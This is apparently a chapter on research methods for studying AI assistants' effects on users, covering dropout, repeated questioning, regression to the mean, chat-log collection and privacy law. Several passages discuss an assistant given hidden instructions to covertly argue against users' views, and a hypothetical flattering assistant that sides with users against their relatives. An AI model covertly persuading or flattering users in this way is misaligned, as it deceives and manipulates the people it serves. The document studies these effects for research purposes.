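Statisticians call data "missing at random" when the chance of a missing answer depends only on things the researchers have recorded. Despite the name, the missing answers may follow a strong pattern. For example, younger people might answer far less often. If age is the only reason, and the researchers know everyone's age, the younger people who answered can stand in for those who didn't.

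Data are missing not at random when the chance that someone answers a question depends on what the answer would be, even among people whose recorded data are the same. Studies of assistants are prone to this because users who have become disillusioned with their assistant have little reason to keep answering questions about it, and users who have become absorbed in it may ignore the questions because they would rather keep talking to it.

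Suppose 100 users would rate their attachment to an assistant after six weeks on a scale from 0 to 100. Twenty disillusioned users would answer 20, sixty would answer 50 and twenty absorbed users would answer 80, so the true average is 50.

| Who stops answering | Average among the rest | Spread (SD) among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 19 |
| 15 disillusioned users | 55 | 15 |
| 10 disillusioned and 10 absorbed users | 50 | 15 |

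If only disillusioned users leave, average measured attachment is 5 points too high. If half of the most attached users also leave, the average is correct, but the researchers will underestimate how much users' attachment has diverged.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) was a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Eighteen participants didn't finish, possibly because the chatbot repeated itself. Ratings of the chatbot improved modestly over the weeks. The study attributes this to growing rapport, but the average may also have risen because bored users left. The study's statistical model accounts for repeated answers from the same people, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if people stopped answering just as they lost patience.

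Researchers can't tell from the answers they have whether the rest are missing at random. If they run the assistant themselves, they can check its logs to see whether someone who stopped answering also stopped chatting or began to chat all night. Velez and colleagues could count messages for all 3,160 people in the lottery, including those who skipped the final survey. Without logs, researchers can pick 50 of the missing people at random and offer them a much larger payment for one short survey. If 40 reply, their answers give a fair idea of what the other missing people would have said.

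### Losing people before the lottery

Velez and colleagues lost 1,227 of their 4,423 enrolled participants during the run-in, the first weeks of the study before they randomly assigned anyone to a treatment. To remain eligible, people had to have completed at least one weekly survey and at least one of the two most recent surveys or tasks. These losses couldn't make the groups differ because they happened before random assignment. After assignment, 81.2% of both the covert group and the group with only the plain assistant answered the final survey, as did 81.3% of the third group.

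The TIME study similarly used its first four-day burst to screen participants. Of the 332 people who installed the app, the researchers enrolled only the 246 who answered at least eight prompts a day.

A run-in protects the comparison between groups by narrowing the population studied. Adults under 30 made up 22.8% of the people who began Velez and colleagues' baseline survey but 18.7% of those in the lottery. In Florida, where the voter file records race, the share of Black voters fell from 8.4% to 6.4%. A run-in also excludes people who quit early and the first weeks of use, when opinions of the assistant may change fastest.

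### Weighting the people who remain

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for losses that researchers can predict. They estimate each person's probability of answering from earlier information, such as age and starting beliefs. They then weight each answer by one divided by that probability, so a person with a 50% chance of answering counts as two people.

Suppose a study starts with 100 lonely people and 100 others. At the end, 50 of the lonely people answer and average 70 on a loneliness scale, and 90 of the others answer and average 30. If the missing people resemble those in their own group who answered, the true average for all 200 is 50.

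Unweighted average = (50 × 70 + 90 × 30) / 140 = 44.3

Weighted average = (50 × 2 × 70 + 90 × 1.11 × 30) / 200 = 50

Weighting fails if the missing people differ from those who answered in some way the researchers didn't record. If the 50 lonely people who left would have averaged 80, the true average is 52.5, but weighting still gives 50. The weighted average also becomes erratic when some people were very unlikely to answer, since a person with a 2% chance of answering counts as fifty people.

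*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used weighting to check whether attrition had hidden a lasting effect. Of 1,104 people invited back a week after chatting with a bot, 924 returned, with somewhat fewer returning in the group whose bot represented the other political side. The researchers used condition, age, gender, starting warmth toward the other side, political extremity and recruitment date to predict who would return, then weighted the results using those predictions. The weighted effect was still not significant and was almost the same as the unweighted one. This rules out bias from those six variables, but not from how annoying people had found the bot.

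Velez and colleagues had planned to use weights only if a test found that the response rate or the mix of people responding differed between groups at p < 0.05. Neither differed by that standard. A rule like this can miss a modest imbalance in a small study, but theirs was large and the response rates were almost identical.

Zhang and colleagues instead used a selection model, which jointly estimates who answers and what they answer, allowing for unmeasured causes of both. People who were more likely to answer the second survey, for reasons outside the model, also tended to engage with chatbots more than the model predicted (a correlation of about 0.3). If that is right, people who had lost interest in their companions were underrepresented, although 108 of the 439 who answered had stopped using Character.AI. But estimates from selection models depend heavily on assumptions about the missing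 people that researchers can't check.

### Lee bounds

Researchers can also work out how wrong their result could be. Suppose 1,000 people get a sycophantic assistant and 1,000 get a neutral one, and 80% of the first group and 74% of the second answer the final survey. The first group then has 60 extra respondents, or 7.5% of its 800, who answered only because of the assistant they got.

Researchers can't tell which 60 people in the sycophantic group would not have answered with the other assistant. The economist David Lee's method covers the two extreme cases by comparing the groups once without the sycophantic group's 60 highest scores and once without its 60 lowest. Apart from chance error, the true effect for people who would have answered with either assistant lies between the two results.

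If scores follow a normal distribution, removing a share q from one end moves the average by

shift = φ(z) / (1 − q)

where z is the cut-off in SD units and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve there. (This φ has nothing to do with the carry-over coefficient in the earlier models.) For q = 0.075, z is 1.44 and φ(z) is 0.142, so the shift is 0.142 / 0.925 = 0.15 SD. An observed effect of 0.10 SD could therefore be anything from −0.05 to 0.25 SD. Many of the effects that researchers look for in this field are smaller than the shift.

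Velez and colleagues' covert effect was 0.034 SD. By the same formula, a gap of about one percentage point in response rates would have brought the lower bound on that effect to zero, which is why the near-identical response rates in their trial matter so much.

The trial in which Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI assistants had unequal losses at follow-up, even though the researchers gave the control group a one-day break partly to prevent them. Two weeks after the trial, 233 of the 306 people assigned to the long break answered the survey (76%), compared with 209 of the 319 in the control group (66%). Removing the extra 14% of long-break respondents could shift that group's average by 0.26 SD, which is more than the 0.16 SD reduction in loneliness. In the worst case, where the extra respondents were exactly the least lonely people in the group, the long break would have made people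 about 0.1 SD lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would narrow the range of possible effects considerably. Still, the persistence of the effect is less certain than its p-value of 0.016 suggests.

Some results hold up despite uneven dropout. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people left during a conversation that argued against a conspiracy theory, 3 left during an irrelevant conversation and none left while reading a list of facts. The main analysis assumed that the beliefs of those who left hadn't changed, which would overstate the chatbot's effect if the argument had hardened their views. Every effect that had been significant kept the same sign under Lee bounds.

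The bounds don't include chance error, which can be larger. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) had people read a briefing before they judged claims, and more people gave up in the groups whose briefings covered strategies. An observed difference of 0.23 had bounds of 0.05 and 0.43, but a confidence interval around those bounds ran from −0.28 to 0.76. Most of those who gave up had also withdrawn on the recruitment platform, which then hid their age and other details, so the researchers couldn't use those details to tighten the bounds.

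Lee's method assumes that one assistant keeps everyone the other would have kept, plus some extra people. But flattery could keep users who enjoy praise and drive away users who find it cloying. Both groups might then have an 80% response rate while containing quite different people, and the method would make no correction even though one was needed. Researchers should therefore compare the starting answers of those who remain in each group, as Velez and colleagues did.

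### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to pay participants. The TIME study offered up to $1,260 for the year, including $10 for each completed burst and a $5 bonus for each day with more than 11 answers, but half of the participants still left. Paying for each answer also rewards people for tapping through questions without reading them. Bouchan and colleagues paid participants the same €30 to €40 regardless of compliance, except in France, where they paid nothing. A flat payment removes the incentive to tap through questions, but it also gives people no financial reason to answer more prompts.

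Shorter surveys take less effort to complete. Bouchan and colleagues cite evidence that compliance drops when a prompt has more than 26 questions, but note that meta-analyses have found conflicting results on whether fewer prompts a day help. Shorter surveys are also less reliable, and researchers may have to drop the comparison questions about beliefs that people never discuss with an assistant.

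Sending prompts in bursts gives people time to recover in between. The TIME study prompted participants on four days in every fourteen, so it could cover up to 104 days of the year. But if a participant quarrels with her brother between bursts and feels better within a week, the study won't record it. Participants could postpone a burst by two days, which probably kept some of them in the study but may have moved prompts away from their most stressful days.

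Researchers can also leave out questions on purpose. Suppose a survey has three core questions and three blocks of four more. Each person answers the core and two randomly chosen blocks, 11 questions instead of 15. Because the gaps are random, they can't bias the results, but they do make them less precise. With 900 people, 600 answer each block, and standard errors for those questions rise by about 22%. Only 300 people answer any given pair of blocks. If the question about how much Marta trusts her assistant is in one block and the question about whether her brother is exploiting her is in another, the other 600 people can't help show whether the two beliefs change together. Researchers who want to know that should put both questions in the core.

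## How being questioned changes the answers

By the final survey of their trial, Velez and colleagues had up to thirteen answers about a basic income from each participant, six from before the treatment and seven from the weekly surveys during it. Few people would otherwise have thought about the subject so often. Answering may have changed some of the participants' opinions, or made them keep opinions they would have dropped.

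When being questioned changes people's answers, psychologists call it reactivity. In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) use the term for changes in whatever the researchers are measuring, in what people do, and in how they use the answer scale. Survey researchers call it panel conditioning when it happens in a panel.

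### What questions do to people

A question draws attention to its subject. If Marta repeatedly answers a phone prompt about whether her brother is taking advantage of her, she may start looking for signs that he is. Spangenberg and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had answered prompts about suicidal thoughts for about six months after leaving psychiatric care. Coders marked 31 transcript passages describing no change in such thoughts, 7 describing prompts intensifying them, and 4 describing prompts triggering them. No interviewee described a prompt leading to a suicidal act. The interviewees were judging causes from memory, and they were a small minority willing to be interviewed, so the counts can't show how common the effect is.

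People also form opinions because someone asks for them. A person who has never considered basic income will still tick an answer. She may then think it over during the week, or read an article she would have skipped, and answer differently the next time. Her two answers look like a change of mind, although she had hardly formed an opinion when she gave the first.

Other people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, because it's quick or because they don't want to seem fickle, and this hides real change. The effect can't have been overwhelming in Velez and colleagues' trial, though, because the people who had the openly persuasive conversation had answered the same three items just before it, and their answers still moved by about half a point.

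Those people may also have changed their answers because they could guess what the researchers were looking for. They were 1.55 SD more inclined to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn. Some may have reported a new opinion out of politeness, and others may have resisted being persuaded. If politeness was more common, the open conversation was less persuasive than it looked, and its large lead over the covert arguments is partly an artefact. Researchers can ask participants what they think the study was about, but they should ask this last because the question itself arouses suspicion.

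Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may also talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers will read the chats, but they offer no data. Marta might not mention her brother at all, and then the assistant would have no chance to influence what she thinks of him. Researchers could test this by storing full chats for a random half of the participants and only the times and lengths of chats for the rest, telling everyone which group they are in, and checking whether the first group chats less.

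The nearest evidence comes from a study of phone use. Bilston and colleagues collected screenshots of screen time before and after their week of prompts, and found no significant change in time spent on the smartphone (p = 0.70) or on social apps (p = 0.30). Participants spent nearly six and a half hours a day on their phones, and judging by the confidence interval, the average changed by less than half an hour in either direction. This is reassuring, but the study had no group without prompts. It also measured only time, and people may well be more guarded about what they say than about how long they use their phones.

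Finally, people get tired of answering. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long study of 706 American adults in which the time needed to answer a prompt fell by 32%, most steeply over the first nine prompts. Much of this speedup is harmless and comes from practice. But in another study it cites, extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% of the total over 49 prompts. Fatigue can make people repeat yesterday's answers long before it makes them drop out, and their beliefs will then look very stable.

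### First answers that run high

Researchers noticed more than fifty years ago that people tend to report fewer symptoms and less distress the second time they answer a questionnaire. Either the first answers are too high or the later ones are too low, and researchers can't tell which from an ordinary study.

In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned people to start on different dates, so that they could compare people answering for the first time with people who had answered before. The participants in one experiment were law graduates about to take the bar examination and their partners. Most kept a diary for 44 days, while others answered the same questions for the first time on a single later day. One of these later groups answered a week after the examination, when the graduates who kept diaries had calmed down. Graduates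 in this group reported a more anxious mood that morning than the diary keepers, by 0.84 SD, and more physical symptoms, by 0.88 SD. Most of them were on vacation by then, so Shrout and colleagues concluded that their first answers were too high. The group contained only 34 couples, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A second experiment, with college students, suggests how much this can distort an estimate of change. Morning anxiety fell by 1.00 SD from the day before an examination to the day after. First reports were 0.56 SD too high on average, so researchers who first asked the day before the examination would have found a fall of 1.56 SD. Similarly, researchers who measured people's anxiety once before they got an assistant and once afterwards could wrongly conclude that the assistant had calmed them.

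Larger experiments have found smaller effects. Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, recruited people online on one day and randomly assigned them to answer either twice or only on the second occasion. When the occasions were a day apart, first-time respondents rated their anxiety 0.33 SD higher than people answering for the second time. When they were two weeks apart, the difference was about 0.12 SD for symptoms of anxiety and depression.

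One explanation is that filling in a first survey makes people less nervous. Anvari and colleagues tested this by asking the early group only about calmness on the first day, and both groups about anxiety on the second. The groups hardly differed in calmness or anxiety. Being asked the same questions again seems to matter, but nobody knows exactly why.

Across their experiments, Shrout and colleagues found that the bias was larger for negative feelings and physical symptoms than for positive feelings, and larger for inner states than for behaviour. The college students' first reports of study time still ran 0.43 SD too high, though the law graduates' were mostly in line with their later ones. The bias was also weaker in the panel, where surveys came every two months, than in the diaries. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no such bias in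 its momentary ratings.

The most useful result for studies of self-image comes from *No Initial Elevation on Personality Self-Reports in an Online Convenience Sample*, by Anvari, Arslan and colleagues. Among 3,329 people, those answering for the first time rated their self-efficacy 0.07 SD lower than those answering for the second time, and life satisfaction was practically the same. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference below 0.16 SD as negligible. That limit is sensible for most purposes, but a bias of 0.07 SD would still be twice the effect that eight weeks of covert arguments had on attitudes.

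The spread of answers can shift as well as the average. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found that this spread, both between people and within them, differed between the first day and a week later. The easiest remedy is to collect several answers before the treatment starts and discard the first.

### When the scale moves

In March, Marta rates her confidence with money at 60 out of 100. Over the spring, she learns about fees and interest rates from her assistant. By June she handles money better, but she also knows how much she used to overlook, so she rates herself at 60 again. Her confidence has risen, and so has her standard for what counts as confident. Psychologists call this change of standard a response shift.

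Stone and colleagues point out that after something extreme, such as the pain of childbirth, people may give a lower rating to a pain they once rated as severe, because the top of the scale now means something worse. What a question means to people can also change. In a 1996 study that Stone and colleagues describe, people who answered an anxiety questionnaire repeatedly came to set a higher threshold for calling themselves anxious.

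Researchers could ask Marta in June to rate her March self again by her present standard. If she says 40, her confidence has risen by 20 points, a change that did not show up in the two surveys. But this relies on her memory, and people who have put work into something like to think they have improved. Researchers could instead have her rate the same fictional person both times, say a woman who pays her bills on time but has no savings. If Marta gives this woman 50 for money skills in March and 35 in June, her standard has gone up. This works only if she judges herself and the fictional woman by the same standard.

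A control group doesn't solve the problem if the assistant itself changes the standards people use to rate themselves. A frank assistant might raise those standards by pointing out people's mistakes, while a flattering one might leave them unchanged. Users of the flattering assistant would then report more confidence at the end, even if both groups had become equally confident.

Researchers can sometimes check people's answers about their behaviour against an outside record. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* (Toledo, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 315 American adults wore a motion sensor on the thigh for a week and reported their activity five times a day. About half, chosen at random, reported on the past two hours, and the rest on the past five minutes. By the statistical model's estimates, the two-hour group's reported activity had fallen by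 about 3 minutes per hour relative to the sensor by the fourth day, but more than half of that gap had closed by the seventh. The five-minute group's reports showed no such drift.

Chat logs could serve as the sensor for questions about how much people use an assistant. If Marta reports less and less use while her logs show steady use, only her reporting has changed. But there is no comparable record of what she believes about her brother.

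### Regression to the mean

Researchers who worry about lonely users often recruit people who score high on loneliness. Those people will probably score lower the next time, whatever happens in between. A score reflects a person's usual level plus whatever was going on that day. Among people with very high scores, more were having an unusually bad day than an unusually good one, and most of those bad days are over by the next survey.

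If the spread of scores is the same on both occasions, the expected second score is

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

where the average is that of the whole population and r is the correlation between the two occasions. With an average of 50 and r = 0.7, people recruited with a score of 80 can be expected to score 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 71 next time. A companion app that did nothing at all would seem to have reduced their loneliness by 9 points.

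The high first answers that Shrout and colleagues found can raise the average of any group, whereas regression to the mean appears only when researchers select or sort people by their scores.

The trial of covert arguments sorted people this way. The assistant argued against people's starting positions, so it pushed them toward the middle, as regression would have done anyway. If supporters averaged 4.3 on the five-point item, the whole sample averaged 3.35, and the correlation between occasions was 0.8, the supporters would drop to 3.35 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 4.11 without hearing any arguments. That is a fall of about 0.2 points, while the estimated effect of the covert arguments was 0.05. Without a comparison group that used the plain assistant, the researchers could have reported a persuasive effect several times too large. That group regressed as well, so comparing the two groups removed the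 regression from the estimate.

A study without a control group can reduce the problem by using one survey to choose participants and another, a week or two later, to measure their baseline. Averaging several baseline answers also helps, since good and bad days partly cancel out.

### Designs that reveal reactivity

The experiments on repeated questioning described so far measured moods, symptoms, personality or behaviour, not beliefs about AI or beliefs that an assistant had helped to shape. Repeated questioning might change a political attitude less than a mood if people have already settled their view, or more if they had never thought about it. Researchers who need to know have to test for this in their own studies.

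The simplest way to test whether questioning changes the answers is to include a group that answers only at the end, as Anvari and colleagues did in their experiments. If its answers match those of people questioned throughout, the questions probably had little effect, at least on average. Keeping such a group was only slightly harder in the two-week experiment, where 33% of the people who had only signed up were missing from the final analysis, compared with 30% of those who had also answered the first survey. Three months without contact would probably lead to greater losses, but researchers could stay in touch by sending this group surveys on other subjects.

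In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed combining this test with a treatment. In the Solomon four-group design, researchers randomly assign who gets the treatment and, separately, who answers questions beforehand. The table gives invented results for a three-month trial of a flattering assistant, with weekly questions added to the usual first survey. The figures show how strongly participants agreed, on average, that a relative was taking advantage of them, on a scale from 0 to 100.

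| | Questioned at the start and every week | Questioned only at the end | Effect of questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering assistant | 60 | 53 | 7 |
| Plain assistant | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| Effect of flattery | 8 | 3 | – |

An ordinary trial would include only the people questioned throughout, and it would report that flattery had an effect of 8 points. The effect was only 3 points when people weren't being asked about their relatives. Perhaps the weekly question prompted participants to discuss the relative with their assistant, and the flattering assistant took their side.

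The same results can be written as an equation:

Yᵢ = β₀ + β₁Tᵢ + β₂Qᵢ + β₃TᵢQᵢ + eᵢ

- Yᵢ is person i's answer at the end.
- Tᵢ is 1 for the flattering assistant and 0 for the plain one.
- Qᵢ is 1 for people questioned throughout and 0 for people questioned only at the end.
- β₀ is the average with the plain assistant and no earlier questions, here 50.
- β₁ is the effect of flattery on people without earlier questions, here 3.
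- β₂ is the effect of questioning on users of the plain assistant, here 2.
- β₃ is the extra effect when flattery and questioning occur together, here 5.
- eᵢ is whatever the rest doesn't predict.

If a trial questions everyone, both groups' averages include β₂, the effect of questioning alone, so subtracting one average from the other removes it. The difference is β₁ + β₃, the assistant's effect without questioning plus any change that questioning makes to that effect. Comparing randomly assigned groups therefore removes reactivity that is the same in every group, but not reactivity that depends on the treatment. β₃ can be negative. If people stick to their earlier answers, for instance, the trial will understate the assistant's influence on people who aren't questioned.

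The design's drawback is its imprecision. With 500 people in each of the four groups and an SD of 20 points, the standard error of β₃ is 20 × √(4/500) = 1.8 points. Researchers would probably detect an interaction of 5 points but could easily miss one of 2, which would matter if the effect of flattery itself were only 3 points.

Researchers can also randomly assign participants to answer a question about their relative every week, once a month, or only at the start and the end. If questions have a cumulative effect, the groups' answers should diverge over time. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* compared prompt frequencies on the reasoning that more prompts should make people monitor themselves more closely. Emotional clarity, or how well people understand what they are feeling, increased over the study, but it did not depend on prompt frequency. So the number of prompts may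 not matter much for this outcome. But a few prompts may have been enough for the full effect, or clarity might have risen without any, and only a group with no prompts could show which.

A simpler precaution is to hide the question of interest among others. Velez and colleagues put their weekly question about a basic income in a survey that also covered other policies and people's opinions of AI systems. Someone who rates several policies every week has little reason to think that one matters more than the rest.

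In the covert group, however, participants could infer from the assistant's remarks why an item was in the survey. They suspected their assistant of trying to persuade them more than users of the plain assistant did, and they rated it as more biased by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, as if about one person in eight had moved up one step. A participant who heard her assistant criticise a basic income on Tuesday and found the item in her survey that week could have connected the two and discounted the argument. People with the plain assistant answered the same item but had no such remarks to connect it with, so comparing the groups wouldn't remove this kind of reactivity.

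The weekly item could also have had the opposite effect, by making people pay closer attention to arguments they would otherwise have skimmed. Everyone in the trial received the item, so the results can't show which happened. Leaving it out for a random half of each group would have answered the question, but it would also have made the weekly estimates less precise.

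## Chat records, consent and privacy

A weekly survey can show that a participant's opinion of her brother has worsened, but not whether her assistant took her side against him. To find out, researchers must see the conversations or rely on her description of them.

Her description may be inaccurate. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) asked 52 people what they mainly used AI for, then compared their answers with chat histories they donated. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. They were particularly bad at reporting "oracle" uses, in which people ask a model subjective questions about their own lives. People ranked an oracle use in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time when it was actually among their top three, compared with 19% for other uses. Self-reports are therefore least accurate for the kind of conversation most likely to change Marta's view of her brother.

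People are better at judging how much they use an assistant than how they use it. In *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers with donated logs and found similar amounts of use per day and per session. But the logs covered a median of four kinds of task, while people reported two, and people described writing paragraph-length prompts far more often than the logs showed. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose assistant remembered earlier chats didn't rate their conversations as more intimate than others did, although the number of personal details in their messages grew faster.

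Chat records can also show when participants have used an assistant to answer a survey. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people to their work on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. But in 55% of the assisted submissions, it had supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude. If Marta asks her assistant how to rate a basic income and submits its answer, the researchers will record that answer as her opinion.

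### A research-built assistant

Velez and colleagues had unusually full records because they ran the assistant themselves. Participants' messages went to a server in a university's Amazon cloud account. The server added the hidden instructions and any handoff document, then sent everything to DeepSeek or Claude. The researchers could read the transcripts on a dashboard. Each invitation carried a single-use code tied to an email address from the voter file, so the team could link participants' chats to their weekly answers, their party and whether they had voted in past elections.

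Linking the records this closely makes analysis easier but would make a leak serious. The records also leave out conversations people have with other assistants. Marta, for example, might ask the new assistant about recipes but keep discussing her brother with the old one.

### Donated histories

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people who had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days. The data took this route:

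1. Participants asked OpenAI for a copy of their data.
2. They uploaded the conversations to the researchers' website. The researchers did not collect the file with the person's name, phone number and email address.
3. They filled in a survey about their use of chatbots and their background. The survey paid $2 and the conversations $5.
4. The researchers stored the chats on secure servers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label them by topic, personal disclosures and other features.
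5. They plan to delete the data within three years of the end of the project.

People wrote most of these chats before they heard of the study, so being recorded can't have influenced those chats. But an old chat history shows only what the assistant told a user, and researchers also need to know what the user believed at the time. To get both, they can survey a panel, but they should wait until after the last survey to ask for chat histories, because seeing the records can change people's plans. In *LLMs as Oracles*, 52 donors saw an analysis of their own chats, and 19 of them said they intended to cut down on oracle use.

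Consent rates depend heavily on what researchers ask for. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), 91.7% of 205 Swiss residents agreed to donate data from a chatbot that the study provided. Neither a label explaining the data's use nor a dashboard for setting conditions changed the rate, though people with the dashboard restricted what researchers could use, for which purposes and for how long. Of the 93 people in Voncken's survey, 24 donated their ChatGPT history. Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had donated a history to an earlier study for their Prolific records as well, and 425 (55%) provided them.

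People who donate their chat records differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, people were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer and had told the chatbots more about themselves. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether heavier users, who worry researchers most, were more or less likely to donate. Recruitment narrows the group further. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, used campus flyers and $10 payments to obtain the chat histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reached 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

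An export also covers only one company's assistant. About three quarters of the donors in the study by Sehgal and colleagues used another AI service more than once a month.

### A logger on the participant's device

A logger records chats as they happen. A browser extension can copy each message and reply from the page, add the time, and send them to the researchers under a participant number. It can cover several assistants and keep chats that a participant later deletes. But an extension on a laptop misses whatever the participant types on a phone. Phones generally stop apps from reading one another's text, so a phone logger records little more than which app was open and for how long, unless it takes screenshots, which would also capture unrelated private information such as bank balances.

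*The Rise of AI Companions* used a less intrusive tool, a Chrome extension that exported each participant's Character.AI chats once. It ran on participants' own computers and let them remove sensitive passages before uploading the file. This protects them, but they will probably remove some of the passages that matter most to a study of self-image.

### Analysis by the company

Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot programme in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR studied Claude conversations without reading them. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person is asking for, and Claude answers it for each of roughly 250,000 conversations. Software then groups similar answers and, according to an appendix by Anthropic, drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. The researcher receives a description of each remaining group and its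 size.

Mistakes are hard to catch this way because nobody can open the conversations to check whether a badly worded question has sorted them into misleading categories. The outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there failed on Claude conversations because people use Claude differently.

Even accurate categories show topics, not beliefs. In Anthropic's October 2026 analysis of 250,000 American conversations, people asked for information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, more often than they asked whom to vote for. The totals don't show whether someone who asks where a candidate stands on rent control supports it, opposes it or is undecided, or whether they thought differently after reading the answer. Repeating the analysis every month would show how the mix of topics changed, but different people might be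 asking each time.

A company that surveys its own users can link their answers to data on how they use its product. For example, the privacy notice for Anthropic's interview studies allows the company to combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use. Outside researchers would need the company to make that link for them.

| Source of records | Who can read the chats | Link to survey answers | What is missing |
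|---|---|---|---|
| Research-built assistant | The research team | Easy, through the account | Chats with other assistants, and people unwilling to switch |
| Donated history | The research team, after the donation | Possible, through a participant number | Deleted chats, and people who refuse |
| Logger | The research team, unless the device sends only labels | Possible, through a participant number | Devices and apps it can't record, and people unwilling to install it |
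| Company analysis | The company's own systems, while outsiders see only totals | Only with the company's help | Other companies' users, and any check against the original chats |

### What the law requires

The European Union's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all of these methods when participants are in the EU. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, including political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and health information. Marta's weekly rating of a basic income reveals a political opinion, and a chat about her insomnia concerns her health, so a study of assistants can hardly avoid sensitive data. The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Another permits scientific research, but only with a basis in EU or national law and with safeguards.

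Two GDPR rights make donation possible. Article 15, the right of access, lets Marta demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, normally within a month. Article 20, the right to portability, lets her obtain a machine-readable copy of the data she has provided and pass it on. Article 20 clearly covers her own messages, but perhaps not the assistant's replies. Researchers who study flattery need the replies, so the right of access suits them better, and Karnam and colleagues relied on it. Half of their donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't protect residents. Those donors presumably got their data because OpenAI offers the download there too.

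Article 5 of the GDPR lets researchers reuse data collected for another purpose and keep them for longer, but Article 89 requires safeguards, such as collecting no more than the study needs and replacing names with codes where possible. Coded data still count as personal data if someone could trace them back to the participant. Participants can withdraw their consent at any time, although this doesn't make earlier analyses unlawful.

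In the United States, the main regulation is the federal Common Rule, which many universities apply even to studies without federal funding. It exempts some low-risk research from full ethics review. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults, which must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect. If researchers deceive participants about the study's purpose, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed beforehand to being unaware of or misled about it.

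Yale and Columbia deemed the covert-persuasion trial exempt. The ethics statement by Velez and colleagues doesn't name the exemption. If it was the one for brief interventions, which allows deception only if participants agree to be misled, reviewers could disagree about whether eight weeks is brief. They could also disagree about whether participants agreed to be misled by accepting that they might see persuasive information.

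### Other people in the chats

Marta can consent to the use of her own messages, but she cannot consent for her brother, whose debts and drinking the messages may describe. Under the GDPR, he has rights over that information too. Article 14 requires researchers to inform him unless doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. He may also be a research subject under the Common Rule, because the definition includes any living person about whom researchers obtain identifiable private information. Even with his name removed, he could still be identified if the chat mentions that he runs the only bakery in their village.

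He could also identify her. Suppose researchers publish the survey answers of 2,000 people without names, and he knows that Marta took part. About 400 are in her age group, including 200 women. Perhaps one in ten of these women lost much of their trust in a relative in April, when he and Marta quarrelled, which leaves 20. If one in ten of those had recovered it by May, when he apologised, two people remain. He can then read all the other answers those two women gave. Each wave of a panel adds another detail that a person's friends and family may recognise.

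### Labels instead of chats

Researchers can avoid holding the chats by classifying them on the participant's device. For example, if a participant discusses a conflict with her brother, a small model on her phone could check whether the assistant sided with her and send the researchers only "yes" or "no" with the date. They would not receive any details about her brother.

Researchers who receive only a classifier's labels, and not the chats, can't ask new questions later or see the classifier's errors, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the assistant raises a certain argument in 34 of 1,000 conversations, roughly the rate at which the covert assistant mentioned a basic income. A classifier that is right 95% of the time, whether or not the argument is there, will find about 32 of the 34. It will also flag about 48 of the other 966, so only 40% of the flagged conversations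 will contain the argument. Researchers could estimate the error rate by asking participants to release a small random sample of chats.

Totals can also give people away. If a company publishes a count one day and the same count without Marta's data the next, the difference shows whether she was in it. Dropping small groups doesn't prevent this when the group is large. Differential privacy does, by adding random noise to each published figure. It guarantees that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means more protection. For a count, the average size of the noise is

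average noise = largest change one person can cause / ε

Suppose 300 of 1,000 participants have discussed a family quarrel with their assistant, and ε is 0.5. One person can change the count by 1, so on average the noise changes the count by 1 / 0.5 = 2 people. In 95% of cases, the published figure will lie between 294 and 306. The factor e^0.5 is 1.65, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Marta was among the 300 could become at most 62% sure after seeing the figure.

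Counting conversations requires much more noise than counting people. If each person may have up to 64 conversations, the noise averages 128 conversations. That barely affects the count for a common topic, but it far exceeds the count of about six for a topic that makes up 0.01% of the group's 64,000 conversations. Counting each person once avoids this problem but doesn't show how much exposure each person had.

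Each release of a repeated measurement also uses up some of the privacy protection. To keep the total ε at 0.5 over eight weekly counts, researchers can give each week an ε of 0.0625. The noise then shifts each count by 16 people on average, and by more than 48 in one week out of twenty. A change of one percentage point, about the size of the covert effect, is only 10 people in 1,000.

### Testing hidden influence with consent

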